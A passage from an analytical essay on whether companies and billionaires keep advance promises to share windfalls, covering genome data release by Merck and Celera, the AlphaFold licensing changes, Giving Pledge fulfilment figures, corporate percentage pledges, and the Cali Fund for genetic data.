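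Merck was willing to give the data away because it made most of its money from small-molecule drugs, which it protected with patents on the molecules. It had no protein drugs or DNA tests that needed patents on gene sequences. Gene fragments were therefore research tools for Merck, while for Incyte and Human Genome Sciences they were products to sell. Once a fragment was public, nobody who discovered it later could patent it. University scientists could also use the free data to work out what the genes did, at public expense, and Merck was confident it would get its share of the resulting drugs.

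The plan only partly worked. Merck started late, and its rivals had already filed patent applications that the American patent office kept secret, so some of the fragments Merck published may have belonged to someone else. Eisenberg (2000), in *Genomics in the public domain*, thought published fragments were unlikely to defeat later patents on whole genes. Free data also did not immediately put the sellers out of business. Incyte had signed eight subscribers by mid-1996, seven of them after Merck's announcement. It could copy every public sequence into its own database and still offer more than the public one.

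Merges is more favorable, and credits Merck with helping to reduce the threat that drug researchers would need licenses from dozens of patent owners. But the patent office also revised its gene patent guidelines between 1999 and 2001, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement Merck caused.

### The SNP Consortium

A few years later, drug companies faced the same problem with *single-nucleotide polymorphisms*, or SNPs, places where people's DNA commonly differs by a single letter. Researchers wanted to use SNPs as markers to find disease genes and predict how patients would respond to a drug. A useful study might need hundreds of thousands of SNPs, and private firms were already collecting them.

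Most drug companies would have preferred that nobody own genome data, but no company could safely stop filing patents while the others continued. Merges takes this point from the legal scholar Richard Epstein, who was writing about gene fragments. If one firm obtained blocking patents, the others would want patents of their own to bargain with.

In April 1999 ten drug companies and the Wellcome Trust formed the SNP Consortium to find SNPs and make them public. Under the consortium's budget, the Trust would give $14 million and each company $3 million over two years, for a total of $44 million (NIH, 1999). Members included Pfizer, Novartis, Bayer and Glaxo Wellcome, and later IBM and Motorola. SmithKline Beecham, which had earlier paid $125 million to keep other firms away from gene fragments, also helped fund the consortium.

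The consortium set out to identify up to 300,000 SNPs and map at least half of them. Better technology and the public genome sequence helped it find more than 1.5 million by the time Coghill reported on its progress for BioWorld. Merges puts the final number at 1.8 million, six times the target.

The consortium deliberately released its data more slowly than Merck had. If it had published a SNP before mapping it, a rival could have combined the SNP with private data and patented the result. To protect its SNPs until they were published, the consortium filed patent applications that it never meant to complete. American law then allowed an applicant to convert an application into a *statutory invention registration*, which gave up the right to a patent but still counted as prior art from its filing date. Anyone who discovered the same SNP after that date could not patent it, even if the consortium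 had not yet published it. The consortium released its mapped SNPs every quarter, about three months after finding them, to members and nonmembers at the same time. Scientists who could not wait had to use the private collections.

Eisenberg noticed that companies behind in a sequencing race were often the ones that "sing the praises of the public domain." Merck and the consortium entered late, when their competitors had large private collections, so they had no lead to lose by publishing.

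Their behavior suggests that, as a rule of thumb, a company shares reliably when sharing harms its rivals more than itself. The rule doesn't require bad motives. Merck's managers may have believed everything they said about open science, and the public got the data either way. But Merck and the consortium spent modest sums on a resource they wanted to exist, and neither gave up a windfall, so their reliability is weak evidence of how a company would act if it had promised to give away its main product.

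### What Celera promised and what it did

Celera Genomics was one such company. On May 11, 1998, Venter and Perkin-Elmer, which made the leading DNA sequencing machines, announced that they were forming the company to sequence the human genome within three years. In June, Venter told a committee of the US House of Representatives what the company would do with the data. He also urged the committee not to cut the budget of the public project, though some people were asking why taxpayers should keep funding it.

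In his prepared statement, he called public availability of the sequence "an essential feature" of the business plan. The company would release data into the public domain at least every three months and the complete human sequence at the end. It would charge for online access and software, sell a database to drug companies, and seek patents on 100 to 300 promising targets. He said publishing the rest would "make the human genome unpatentable."

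This was a weak advance commitment. Venter described the releases as a plan, Congress gave him nothing in return, and no one could have sued the company for dropping the plan.

According to Eisenberg, Celera was still promising in 2000 to make the raw sequence free, but the timing and details seemed to have changed. She saw two reasons for the company to keep promising this. Other scientists would not believe that Celera had sequenced the genome unless they could check the data, and customers might still pay for earlier access and better software. But Celera worried that competitors would repackage the free data and sell it.

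The journal *Science* published Celera's genome in February 2001 on terms that reflected this worry. Scientists could get the data free for noncommercial use in pieces of up to one million bases, about a three-thousandth of the genome. Anyone who wanted more had to subscribe or sign an agreement with the company. Celera did not deposit the sequence in GenBank, the public database, although its version included data that the public laboratories had deposited there.

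Celera's subscription business did well for a short time. *Celera to Quit Selling Genome Information* (Pollack, 2005) reports that about 25 companies and 200 academic institutions subscribed at its peak. A single academic might pay thousands of dollars a year and a large drug company millions. Celera's revenue reached $121 million in the year to June 2002, but by then the public project was giving away much the same information. The company forced Venter out that year and turned to developing drugs. Subscribers let their contracts lapse, and by 2005 Celera expected revenue of about $30 million.

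In April 2005 Celera announced that it would stop selling its genome data. On July 1 it began publicly releasing 30 billion base pairs of human, mouse and rat sequence (Open Access News, *Celera moves genome data from fee to free*, 2005). Much of the human data duplicated what was already free, but the mouse and rat data came from strains that the public project had not used.

| What Venter said in 1998 | What Celera did | Verdict |
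|---|---|---|
| Sequence the human genome within three years | Published it in February 2001, with help from public data | Kept |
| Release data into the public domain at least every three months | Kept its human sequence out of GenBank until 2005 | Abandoned |
| Release the complete human sequence when the project ended | Offered restricted access in 2001 and full release in 2005 | Rewritten, then carried out four years late |
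| Sell online access and a database | Sold subscriptions until 2005 | Kept |

Celera kept its promises when doing so was profitable. Releasing the sequence every quarter, as promised, would have hurt Celera more than any competitor because the sequence was its product. By the time Celera released the data in 2005, the public project had destroyed most of the data's commercial value. A sister company, Applied Biosystems, was selling tests for particular genetic variants, and its executives hoped that free data would lead more scientists to order them. Celera still held back some newer information that it was using to develop diagnostics. Venter welcomed the release as a precedent for companies with data that had "little or no commercial value," which describes Celera's data accurately but sets a low standard for sharing.

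### What the restrictions cost

In a study published in 2013, the economist Heidi Williams tested whether the four-year delay mattered. In 2001 Celera held the sequences of some genes that the public laboratories had not yet sequenced. Those laboratories sequenced the same genes by 2003, when the public project finished its own sequence, and each gene became free to use once they had done so. Williams compared Celera's genes with genes that the public project had sequenced first, which had been free from the start. For each gene, she counted the scientific papers linking it to a human trait or disease and checked whether anyone had developed a diagnostic test from it.

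Williams found that Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30 percent, a result that Cook-Deegan and colleagues find convincing. The effect lasted after the restrictions ended, apparently because research on a gene builds on earlier research, so the genes that scientists started studying later remained less developed.

The comparison depends on the two groups of genes being alike in other ways. Celera's genes were not assigned at random, and if the public centers started with the most interesting regions, Celera's genes would have attracted less research anyway. Williams also tracked the same genes before and after they became free, which removes differences that stay constant over time. Scientists put off by Celera's terms may have studied other genes instead, in which case the total loss to science was smaller than the loss for Celera's genes.

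Williams's benchmark is a world in which these genes had always been in the public domain. That is the right benchmark for judging the promise Venter made in 1998, but it is less suitable for judging whether Celera left the world better off, because someone would have had to pay for the sequencing and competition from Celera may have sped up the public project. When the subscriptions ended, the chief scientific officer of Applied Biosystems himself claimed that the competition had done so.

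### Sharing after 2003

The public sector's own rule became more complicated as the Human Genome Project neared completion. In 2003 the Wellcome Trust called a meeting in Fort Lauderdale, Florida, on projects meant to produce data for other scientists. The participants kept rapid release for long stretches of sequence from any organism but asked users to credit the laboratories that produced the data. They also accepted that a scientist testing a particular hypothesis did not have the same duty to share. In 2009 participants at a workshop in Toronto extended early release to large reference collections outside genomics and asked users to let the producers publish the first overall analysis of their data.

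Both statements restored part of the head start that laboratories had given up in Bermuda. Other programs restored more. In one group of projects that linked genes to diseases, only the original contributors could submit papers for nine months. Since 2007 the NIH has required the studies of this type that it funds to deposit their data in a database, but a committee decides who may see information about individuals.

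Privacy explains some of this. The reference genome was a shared map, whereas later studies collected DNA and medical records from people who had often agreed only to limited uses. But scientists also still competed with one another and held on to data. *The broken promise that undermines human genome research* (Powell, 2021) reports that scientists still struggle to get the data they need, even though the field has genetic data on tens of millions of people and journals and funders have adopted the sharing principles.

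A similar tightening happened much faster at DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google's parent company. Its AlphaFold system predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence. In July 2021 DeepMind published the code for AlphaFold 2 and, with the European Bioinformatics Institute, opened a free database of predictions. A year later the database covered more than 200 million proteins, and companies could use it as freely as universities.

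AlphaFold 3 appeared in *Nature* in May 2024 without its code. Outsiders could use it only through a website that limited daily predictions and barred commercial work. After scientists protested, DeepMind promised to release the model for academic use within six months. It did so that November but still barred commercial use.

By then DeepMind's parent company also owned Isomorphic Labs, which uses this technology to design drugs. It had incorporated Isomorphic in February 2021 and announced it that November. An unrestricted AlphaFold 3 would have helped Isomorphic's competitors. The timing doesn't fully fit this explanation for the restrictions, since Isomorphic already existed when DeepMind opened the free database, and the database's largest expansion came a year later. Still, the terms changed most for AlphaFold 3, which drug companies would have found most useful because it could also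 predict how a protein binds to a potential drug.

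## Wealthy individuals who pledge to give away their fortunes

Merck published gene data partly because doing so weakened its rivals. A billionaire who gives half of a fortune to charity gets a tax deduction and some admiration, but these are worth far less than the gift. Personal pledges are therefore a better test of whether people will give away a windfall when doing so makes them poorer.

The best-known promise of this kind is the Giving Pledge, which Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and the investor Warren Buffett started in 2010. The Chronicle of Philanthropy calls it a "public, nonbinding promise" and traces it to a dinner David Rockefeller hosted a year earlier for guests worth about $130 billion together. Signers promise to give at least half their wealth to charity, during their lives or in their wills. Only billionaires and people who would be billionaires if they had given less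 away may sign. The campaign began with 40 Americans and now has more than 250 signers from 30 countries.

### Why a living signer can hardly break the pledge

The Giving Pledge specifies three of the six parts of a complete commitment: the amount, a very broad class of recipients, and the signer's death as the final date. It does not name anyone who could sue to enforce it. According to its *Frequently asked questions*, the campaign is "not an oversight organization" and signers decide when and how to give.

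Signers can fulfill the pledge through their wills, so an 80-year-old who has given nothing has not broken it. People outside the family usually don't know what the will contains, and the signer can rewrite it at any time. The pledge also doesn't specify when to measure the fortune, which may be fifty times larger at death than at signing. Nor does it specify whether money already in trust for the children counts toward the fortune.

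Signing the Giving Pledge can reveal little about what a person has arranged to give. *The Giving Pledge at 15* (Collins, DeVaan and colleagues, 2025), the most thorough attempt so far to check who has paid, describes the case of Albert Ueltschi, who made his money in aviation safety. He signed in 2012, a month before he died. He had already moved about half of his assets into trusts for his heirs, and his will left nothing to charity if no estate tax was in force at his death. The tax was in force, so the charities got their money.

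### The Institute for Policy Studies' count

Collins and colleagues work at the Institute for Policy Studies (IPS), a research center that studies inequality and wants stricter rules for foundations. They criticize the pledge, but they published their data for others to check. They collected foundations' tax returns, press reports and donors' own announcements, and compared these with estimates of each signer's wealth. For living signers, they divided total giving by the sum of giving and current wealth, so someone who has given $1 billion and has $3 billion left scores 25 percent.

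In 2010, 57 American individuals, couples and families signed the Giving Pledge. By 2025, 32 of these were still billionaires, 11 were alive but had fallen below a billion dollars, and 14 had died. The 32 billionaires were worth a combined $908 billion, 283 percent more than in 2010, or 166 percent more after inflation. Only three had become poorer. As a group they had given away 17.8 percent. Only one couple, Laura and John Arnold, had reached half, having given $4.76 billion with $2.93 billion left.

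The detailed figures show that only one couple had fulfilled the pledge among the living 2010 signers who were still billionaires. News reports repeated the broader claim that only one living couple from 2010 had done so. Collins and colleagues think seven of the 11 who were no longer billionaires fell below that level largely because they gave so much away. David and Barbara Green, for example, gave away their retail chain, Hobby Lobby, after their wealth had reached $13.7 billion, and have very probably given away more than half their fortune. The count therefore leaves out some of the people most likely to have kept the promise.

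It should be clear after signers die whether they kept the pledge, and 22 American signers from all years had died by the time of the study. Collins and colleagues report that 8 of them had given away at least half of their wealth and 13 had not, which leaves one unaccounted for. Their wealth figures are also inconsistent, since they put the combined wealth of 14 of the deceased signers at $59 billion and that of all 22 at $43.4 billion.

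A more serious problem is that the formula for signers who have died counts bequests twice. Collins and colleagues divide everything a person gave, including bequests, by the sum of that giving and the person's wealth at death, which already includes the bequests. A signer who gave nothing in life and left everything to charity would score only 50 percent. David Rockefeller, who hosted that first dinner, gave about $1 billion in life and left $700 million of his $3.3 billion estate to charity. He gave 34 percent by the formula and 40 percent with the bequest counted once, short of half either way. Collins and colleagues report 77 percent for the hotel heir Barron Hilton, but their formula would give about 44, so they seem to have varied their calculations from case to case.

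Some estates are also still paying out. Paul Allen, the Microsoft cofounder, had given away $2 billion by the time he died in 2018, and he left $20 billion. Nearly $1 billion more had reached his foundation by the time of the study. A year after the study, his estate sold the Seahawks for $9.6 billion. If all the proceeds go to charity, he will have given more than half of what he had at his death, though the estate has grown since.

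### Half of what?

Much of the disagreement is about which denominator to use. Suppose Clara signs the pledge with $10 billion. Her investments grow 9 percent a year, and at the end of each year she gives away 5 percent of what she has. Her fortune therefore grows 3.55 percent a year (1.09 × 0.95 = 1.0355). After 15 years she has $16.9 billion, 69 percent more than when she signed. Her annual gifts start at $545 million, grow with her fortune, and total about $10.55 billion.

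| Measure | Calculation (billions) | Result | Has she given half? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gifts as a share of her fortune at signing | 10.55 / 10 | 105.5% | Yes |
| Gifts as a share of what she has left | 10.55 / 16.9 | 63% | Yes |
| Gifts as a share of gifts plus what she has left | 10.55 / 27.4 | 38% | No |
| Wealth forgone as a share of what she would have had without giving | 19.5 / 36.4 | 54% | Yes |

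Clara could truthfully say that she has given away more than her entire original fortune, but Collins and colleagues would put her at 38 percent. At her present pace, she would need about 30 years to reach half on their measure. To reach half in 15 years, she would have to give almost 7 percent a year.

The IPS measure is the closest of the four to the ordinary meaning of "half of your wealth," but it penalizes people who give early because it counts each gift at its value on the day it was made. If Clara had kept everything for 15 years and then given away half, she would have scored 50 percent. The venture capitalist John Doerr and his wife Anne put $34 million into their foundation between 2001 and 2016, mostly in shares of companies such as Amazon and Google. The shares rose so much that the foundation has made an estimated $583 million in grants.

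Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan are an extreme version of Clara. By 2025 they had given an estimated $9.8 billion, more than twice the $4 billion they were worth in 2010. In March 2025 they were worth $173 billion, so their gifts were 5.4 percent of their gifts and wealth combined. By July their fortune had grown to $243 billion, and the same gifts were 3.9 percent of the total.

### The Giving Pledge's answer, and what the data can show

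In March 2026 Taryn Jensen, the campaign's interim head, said that many signers had already met their commitments and others were working toward them. She was responding to criticism from the investor Peter Thiel, not to the IPS study. *Peter Thiel is actively convincing billionaires to abandon the Giving Pledge* (Angelo, 2026) describes that criticism. The campaign's website lists people who "have met or are well on their way to meeting" the pledge but doesn't separate the two groups. The list includes David Rockefeller, who died in 2017 and so can't still be working toward the pledge. It may not account for the trusts for his children, which held most of his estate.

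Donors don't have to disclose every gift, so Collins and colleagues must have missed some. But missed gifts can't change the overall picture. For the 32 billionaires to have given half as a group, they would need to have given away about $700 billion more, unnoticed, which is nearly twice what all individuals in the United States give in a year. The study is solid evidence that the signers' wealth has grown much faster than their giving. It can't show that living signers have broken their promise, because they have until death to keep it. It also includes too few deaths, and too many unsettled estates, to give a reliable rate of fulfillment.

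The original signers of the Giving Pledge have given an estimated $206 billion, of which $164 billion, or 80 percent, went to private foundations, mostly their own. At least $5 billion more went to *donor-advised funds*, charitable accounts that give donors an immediate tax deduction but don't have to pay out any money each year. The true figure is probably higher, because these funds don't have to name their donors. The Giving Pledge counts both kinds of gift.

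A donor can't take back money given to a foundation, which makes the gift much firmer than a pledge, but the family can often decide when a working charity receives it. The law requires foundations to pay out about 5 percent of their assets a year. The foundations of the Giving Pledge's living original signers paid out more, with a median of 9.2 percent in 2023. But payouts don't always go directly to working charities. The hedge fund manager Paul Singer's foundation sent 73 percent of its grants over ten years to his own donor-advised funds.

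### Warren Buffett rewrites his plan

In 2010, Buffett promised more than 99 percent of his wealth to philanthropy. He died on December 1, 2026, aged 96. *What will happen to Warren Buffett's fortune?* (Hanson, 2026) reports that he had given away at least $66 billion and left about $157.5 billion. The IPS formula for living signers gives him a score of 30 percent at his death. If his estate follows his plan, his final score will be about 99 percent, so a low score during a signer's life is a poor guide to the final one.

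Buffett kept to the amount he pledged but changed much else about the pledge. For two decades most of the money, more than $47 billion, went to the Gates Foundation. In July 2026 he left it out and gave only to four family foundations, as *Warren Buffett breaks from a 'lifetime' pledge to the Gates Foundation* (Lake, 2026) had anticipated two weeks earlier. Buffett called Gates's association with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein "distasteful," but said he made the change because his children were ready to distribute his wealth.

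Buffett also changed the timing. In 2010 he wanted charities to spend all the money within ten years of his estate being settled, leaving nothing in endowments. *Warren Buffett changed the giving plan for his $160 billion fortune twice* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a June 2024 plan that gave his three children about ten years after his death to distribute the money by unanimous vote. The final plan requires the shares to reach the family foundations by the end of 2034 but sets no date for spending the proceeds. Charities as a whole will probably get what Buffett promised, but the Gates Foundation, which had received the most, had no say in losing its place in his plan.

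### Feeney, Turner and the Founders Pledge

Of the 22 Giving Pledge signers who have died, only Chuck Feeney, who made his money in duty-free shops, gave away his whole fortune while he was alive. In 1984 he quietly signed over his stake in the business to the foundation that became Atlantic Philanthropies. The foundation gave away about $8 billion and closed in 2020, three years before he died. Because he had already transferred the asset, he had no large pledge left to reconsider. His giving can't be credited to the Giving Pledge, however, because his example helped inspire the pledge.

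In September 1997, Ted Turner, the founder of CNN, promised $1 billion to support the United Nations, about a third of his wealth at the time. The UN did not accept private donations, so he set up the United Nations Foundation instead. Collins and colleagues list the $1 billion as given. They put his total giving at $1.1 billion or more and his remaining wealth at $2.8 billion, which comes to 28 percent by their formula. Turner therefore kept his 1997 promise but was still well short of his 2010 one. A promise of a fixed dollar amount can be checked without knowing the giver's wealth, but recipients get no share of the growth if the fortune increases.

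A London charity has run the Founders Pledge, which is separate from the Giving Pledge, since 2015. Entrepreneurs sign a legally binding promise to donate a chosen percentage of what they personally receive when they sell their shares. Many sign as early as Ana did, but they are bound by a contract with another party, and the payment falls due when they have cash. The pledge by Anthropic's founders to give away 80 percent is looser. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the company's filing describes it as voluntary and revocable.

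The Founders Pledge ought to have a better record than the Giving Pledge, but its totals for money pledged and donated don't show whether it does. A large gap between the amounts pledged and donated may only mean that members haven't sold their shares yet or that their companies failed. A more useful measure would be the share of members who sold and then paid in full, which can't be calculated from the totals.

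### Thiel's campaign and the departures

Peter Thiel, a cofounder of PayPal, told the New York Times in 2026 that he had discouraged people from signing the Giving Pledge and "gently encouraged them to unsign it." He called it an "Epstein-adjacent, fake boomer club" and said that most of the signers he had talked to had at least expressed regret. He had earlier warned Elon Musk that his money would go to "left-wing nonprofits that will be chosen by Bill Gates." He was mistaken, because signers choose their own charities and the campaign distributes no money.

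Few signatories are known to have departed from the Giving Pledge. Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, signed in 2019 and withdrew in 2024, according to Newser's *Billionaires Are Starting to Cool to the Giving Pledge*. His letter disappeared from the website without a public explanation. In 2025 Larry Ellison, the cofounder of Oracle, said he was "amending" his commitment so that he could fund his own research institute, among other things, according to Entrepreneur's *Warren Buffett Defends the Giving Pledge as 'Billionaire Backlash' Grows*. Neither man needed anyone's permission to make these changes. Collins and colleagues had estimated Ellison's giving at just over $1 billion out of a fortune of $162 billion.

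Fewer billionaires are also signing the pledge. More than a hundred joined in the first five years and only a few dozen in the last five, including 4 in 2024 and 14 in 2025. Much of this decline came before Thiel's interview, so he may be describing a loss of enthusiasm more than causing it.

### Musk's promise of a share for every child

Musk signed the Giving Pledge in 2012 and had given an estimated $8.4 billion by 2025, about 2 percent on the IPS formula. On October 19, 2026, in response to Anthropic's announcement of a share fund, he promised to give "one of my SpaceX shares to every kid in America" in 2027 and called it "the first of many." *Musk pledges 1 SpaceX share for every child in America* (Berkowitz, 2026) valued the gift at about $10.5 billion and noted that Musk did not define "kid" or "many."

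He already owned the shares, so the first installment is a delayed but otherwise ordinary gift. Only the later installments resemble an advance commitment, because nobody can know their value yet.

The terms changed within six weeks. On November 25 SpaceX (2026) announced that it would put one newly issued share into every "currently active" Trump Account, a government-created investment account for children, and that Musk would match it. Two shares in each of nearly 70 million accounts would be worth almost $18 billion (Lin, 2026, *Elon Musk vows SpaceX share for 'all kids in America every year'*). The new shares dilute existing owners by about 0.5 percent. Musk owns roughly 45 percent of the company, so other shareholders bear a little over half the cost of its contribution. SpaceX has not said whether accounts that no parent has claimed will qualify, and in its announcement it cautions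 investors "not to place undue reliance" on its statements about future contributions.

The company's shares are due in December 2026 and Musk's in June 2027, when he becomes free to transfer them. On Thanksgiving he added that he would give every child another share each year, without saying how. Seventy million shares are a little over 1 percent of his holding, so if he gave away that many each year, he would need more than 40 years to give away half of it.

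### Do people give more if they promise first?

The "give if you win" experiments by Kellner and colleagues suggest that people promise more from money they might win than they give once they have won it. *Give More Tomorrow* (Anna Breman, 2011) reports a similar pattern in a field experiment with people who already gave to a charity every month. They agreed to larger increases in their donations when the increases would begin later rather than immediately, and the difference remained a year later.

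In both cases collection was easy. Experimenters who hold the prize can take out the promised share before paying the winner, and a monthly donor has to act to stop a payment. The results are less encouraging when people can fail to pay. *The Pledging Puzzle* (James Andreoni and Marta Serra-Garcia, 2021) found that many people went back on revocable promises, though thanking those who had pledged made them more likely to pay. Such experiments also involve short delays and sums that are tiny next to a founder's fortune. The evidence supports something like the Founders Pledge, an early promise with payment due at the sale, better than a promise to give away half one's fortune by the time one dies.

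Nobody has a proper comparison group for testing whether pledging makes billionaires give more. The Giving Pledge points out that four of the five most generous American philanthropists of 2026 are signers, but people who already meant to give are more likely to sign. Warren Buffett had committed his Berkshire shares four years before the pledge existed. *George Soros never signed the Giving Pledge* (Lake, 2026) reports that Soros has given away an estimated 76 percent of his fortune.

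## Companies that promise a fixed share of profit or equity

Companies also promise percentages, usually much smaller than the half that billionaires pledge. 1 percent is common, and 5 percent is generous. A *percentage promise* fixes the fraction in advance, so the amount depends on how the company does. The *base* is what the company takes the fraction of, usually its profit, revenue or stock.

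### One percent of what?

Suppose Dora founds a software company and promises 1 percent. The table shows what that would mean in three later years.

| | Ordinary year | Bad year | Windfall year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $2 billion | $1.5 billion | $5 billion |
| Profit | $200 million | Loss of $100 million | $2 billion |
| Value of the company | $6 billion | $2 billion | $60 billion |
| 1% of profit, paid that year | $2 million | Nothing | $20 million |
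| 1% of revenue, paid that year | $20 million | $15 million | $50 million |
| Value of 1% of the stock, given once at the start | $60 million | $20 million | $600 million |

Promising a share of revenue costs Dora ten times as much as promising a share of profit in the ordinary year, and in the bad year she has to pay $15 million while losing money. But revenue is hard to dispute, unlike the profit that Miami-Dade County and Jeffrey Loria fought over.

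The stock looks far more generous because it is given once, while the other two gifts recur. Dora's company is worth thirty times its profit in both the ordinary year and the windfall year, so 1 percent of the stock is worth thirty years of profit payments at that year's level. In principle, stock is also a claim on future profits. The practical difference is that a profit share needs a manager to approve a payment every year, including the year when the payment is ten times larger than usual. A charity that received its stock in the first week needs nothing more from Dora, although it may sell too early. Some founders go much further and give a foundation control of the business.

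### The Five Percent Club

From 1935, American tax law let companies deduct charitable gifts of up to 5 percent of their taxable income. Few gave nearly that much, and the average was closer to 1 percent. The Dayton family's department store company in Minneapolis began giving the full 5 percent in 1946. In 1976 the city's chamber of commerce founded a Five Percent Club for companies that did the same, and about two dozen joined.

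Members signed no contract with any charity, but the chamber recognized them publicly, in a city where the heads of the big companies knew each other. The sociologist Joseph Galaskiewicz studied corporate giving in Minneapolis and St. Paul in the years after the club began, and found that companies gave more when their executives belonged to the same social circles as the local philanthropic leaders. Generous executives probably sought each other out, which may explain some of this pattern. Still, a chief executive who quietly cut the gift would have kept meeting people who noticed.

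These companies mostly didn't compete with one another. A department store gave away 5 percent of its profit even though nothing protected it against competition from a rival chain that gave 1 percent. So a company can keep a percentage promise without its rivals making the same one, at least when it has an audience whose opinion it values.

Giving may also benefit the company. O'Keefe and colleagues list better relations with governments and citizens among the expected benefits of promising to share. In 1987 an outside company tried to take over Dayton Hudson, as the Dayton business was by then called. Minnesota's governor called a special session of the legislature, which quickly passed a law making hostile takeovers harder. Dayton Hudson's reputation for giving helped its case, although being a large local employer would have mattered a great deal by itself.

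The club later became the Keystone Program and added a tier for companies that gave 2 percent, which made membership less demanding. Dayton Hudson became Target, which continued to advertise its 5 percent for decades. But the takeover attempt had exposed a weakness in the arrangement. Each year's managers had to renew the gift, and new owners in another city would have had little reason to care what people in Minneapolis thought of them.

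### Google's 1 percent

Before Google went public in 2004, its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, wrote to prospective shareholders that they planned to set up a foundation and give it "employee time and approximately 1% of Google's equity and profits in some form."

In 2005 Google put $90 million into the new Google Foundation. That was about 6 percent of the year's profit of roughly $1.5 billion, compared with the 1 percent it had promised. But it was only about a tenth of the promised equity, since 1 percent of the stock was around 3 million shares, worth some $900 million that autumn. Google said it would contribute the value of the shares over up to twenty years. It ran most of its philanthropy through Google.org, a division of the company that could invest in businesses and lobby as well as make grants. Google's managers therefore controlled the money until they chose to spend it.

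Timing mattered a great deal. After later stock splits, 3 million shares from 2005 would have become 120 million, worth about $23 billion at the end of 2024. A foundation that had received the shares outright and kept them would have been among the largest in the world.

Google's record on the profit share is less clear. In 2017 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised $1 billion in grants to nonprofits over five years. Alphabet, Google's parent company, earned about $241 billion from 2018 through 2022, so the promised grants equaled about 0.4 percent of profit, while 1 percent would have been $2.4 billion. But Google also gives nonprofits free advertising and its employees' time, which could count under the words "in some form." Google has either fallen well short of 1 percent or exceeded it, depending on how one values advertising that might otherwise have gone unsold. The founders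 wrote only that they "intend" to give this share, and they named no one who could ask for an accounting.

### Salesforce and Pledge 1%

Salesforce, which sells business software over the internet, made a similar promise when Marc Benioff and his partners started it in 1999. It pledged to give 1 percent each of its equity, its product and its employees' time. Benioff has often said this was easy because the company had hardly any of the three. He was in Ana's position, but unlike Google, Salesforce put the stock into a separate foundation near the start.

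In 2014 Salesforce, the software company Atlassian and others launched Pledge 1% to spread the idea. Thousands of companies have joined, most of them small. Each member chooses whether to give equity, profit, product, time or a combination of these, so two companies can both keep the pledge while contributing very different amounts of value.

Donated time is easy to count, since one percent of a working year is about two and a half days per employee. Donated product is much harder to value. If Dora gives nonprofits 1 percent of her software, she can value the gift at $20 million using the list price, but she gives up less than that, because an extra copy costs her almost nothing to supply and many of the recipients would never have bought one. The nonprofits may still benefit a great deal.

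Equity is the only part of the pledge that grows with a windfall without further decisions, provided the company transfers the stock. A company that has only announced the pledge can delay the transfer. Members report their own giving and no outside auditor checks it, so the number of signers is a poor measure of how much charities have received.

### From the HUGO recommendation to the Cali Fund

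The companies in Minneapolis and California chose their own percentages. In genetics, other people have twice chosen percentages for companies.

In April 2000 the ethics committee of HUGO, the international body of geneticists that published the Bermuda Principles, issued a statement on sharing the benefits of genetic research. It recommended that profit-making companies devote 1 to 3 percent of annual net profit to health care infrastructure or humanitarian work. The committee had no grants or memberships it could withdraw to enforce the recommendation, and giving that share of profit never became normal practice in the industry.

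Governments backed the second attempt. The Convention on Biological Diversity is a UN treaty under which nearly every country has promised to conserve nature and share what people earn from its genes. In November 2024, at a conference in Cali, Colombia, the treaty's members created a fund to collect a share of the income companies earn from *digital sequence information*, the genetic data in public databases. Companies now often use this data without handling the plant or microbe it came from.

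The founding decision, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources* (2024), covers companies that use the data, directly or indirectly, and exceed two of three thresholds, averaged over three years: $20 million in assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit. These companies "should" contribute an indicative 1 percent of their profit or 0.1 percent of their revenue. The decision lists sectors such as drugs, cosmetics, plant breeding and information services, including artificial intelligence. Public databases and universities are not expected to contribute. At least half of the money should, where appropriate, go to Indigenous peoples and local communities.

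The two rates produce the same contribution for a company that keeps 10 percent of its revenue as profit, as Dora's does in the ordinary year, when she would owe $2 million either way. In the windfall year, 1 percent of profit is $20 million but 0.1 percent of revenue is only $5 million. If she may pick the lower amount, her contribution rises two and a half times while her profit rises tenfold, so the formula lets companies contribute a smaller share of their profit when they have had a windfall.

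### Seven thousand dollars

A preparatory document for the fund, which opened in February 2025, had mentioned the possibility of raising $1 billion a year. By October 20, 2026, the fund had received $7,085, according to The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026). The British company Prozomix gave $5,000, the Belgian company E-BIOM gave $1,085, and the British start-up TierraViva AI gave $1,000. Two others had promised a further total of $3,571.

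TierraViva AI was the only contributor to the Cali Fund in its first year. *The Cali Fund Consolidated Annual Financial Report 2025* (UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office, 2026) records the company's $1,000 contribution, $7 in interest and a $10 administration fee.

In a letter to the head of the treaty's secretariat, TierraViva AI (2025) explained that it was too small to meet the threshold for owing money to the fund and was giving to show its support. It also promised to give more as the business grew, though it did not name an amount. Few companies have made the fund a commitment in advance. Carbon Brief's *Cali Fund aiming to raise billions for nature* reports that research by TierraViva AI's chief executive, Paul Oldham, helped inform the list of sectors that the fund covers.

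### Why the companies haven't paid

No law requires companies to contribute. Planet Tracker's *Could corporates end up paying USD 2bn for genetic data?* points out that the word "should" makes the contributions voluntary, although any country could make them compulsory for its own companies. The founding decision only invites governments to encourage payment. Pakhi Das of the charity Plant-for-the-Planet told AFP, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that by October 2026 no country had passed a law to do so or was even discussing one.

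Juliette Landry of IDDRI, a Paris research institute, said in the same report that a company may well ask why it should contribute when its competitors don't. This is a real obstacle, but the sums involved make it look smaller. A drug company with $50 billion in revenue and $10 billion in profit could satisfy the formula with $50 million, half of 1 percent of its profit, which wouldn't cripple it against a competitor. It is more likely a problem for the manager who has to explain to shareholders why theirs was the only large company to volunteer. The SNP Consortium's members also paid voluntarily, but they knew who else was paying and they wanted the data.

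Some companies also want safeguards on how recipients will spend the money, and some fear paying twice, once to the fund and again to the country where the organism came from. A contributor gets a certificate that frees it from further claims under the fund for that year, but the founding decision doesn't change national laws, so individual governments could still ask for more.

The drug industry objects to the design of the scheme itself. Guilherme Cintra of the International Federation of Pharmaceutical Manufacturers and Associations told AFP that it overlaps with existing law and rests on "inaccurate assumptions about how data is used in the discovery of medicines." He attributed low participation to these problems, not to a lack of commitment to biodiversity. The federation has also tried to change the terms, calling for a "radical rethink" in documents described in *How Big Pharma Tried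 to Weaken the Rules of the UN's Nature Fund* (Sherrington and Healy, 2026).

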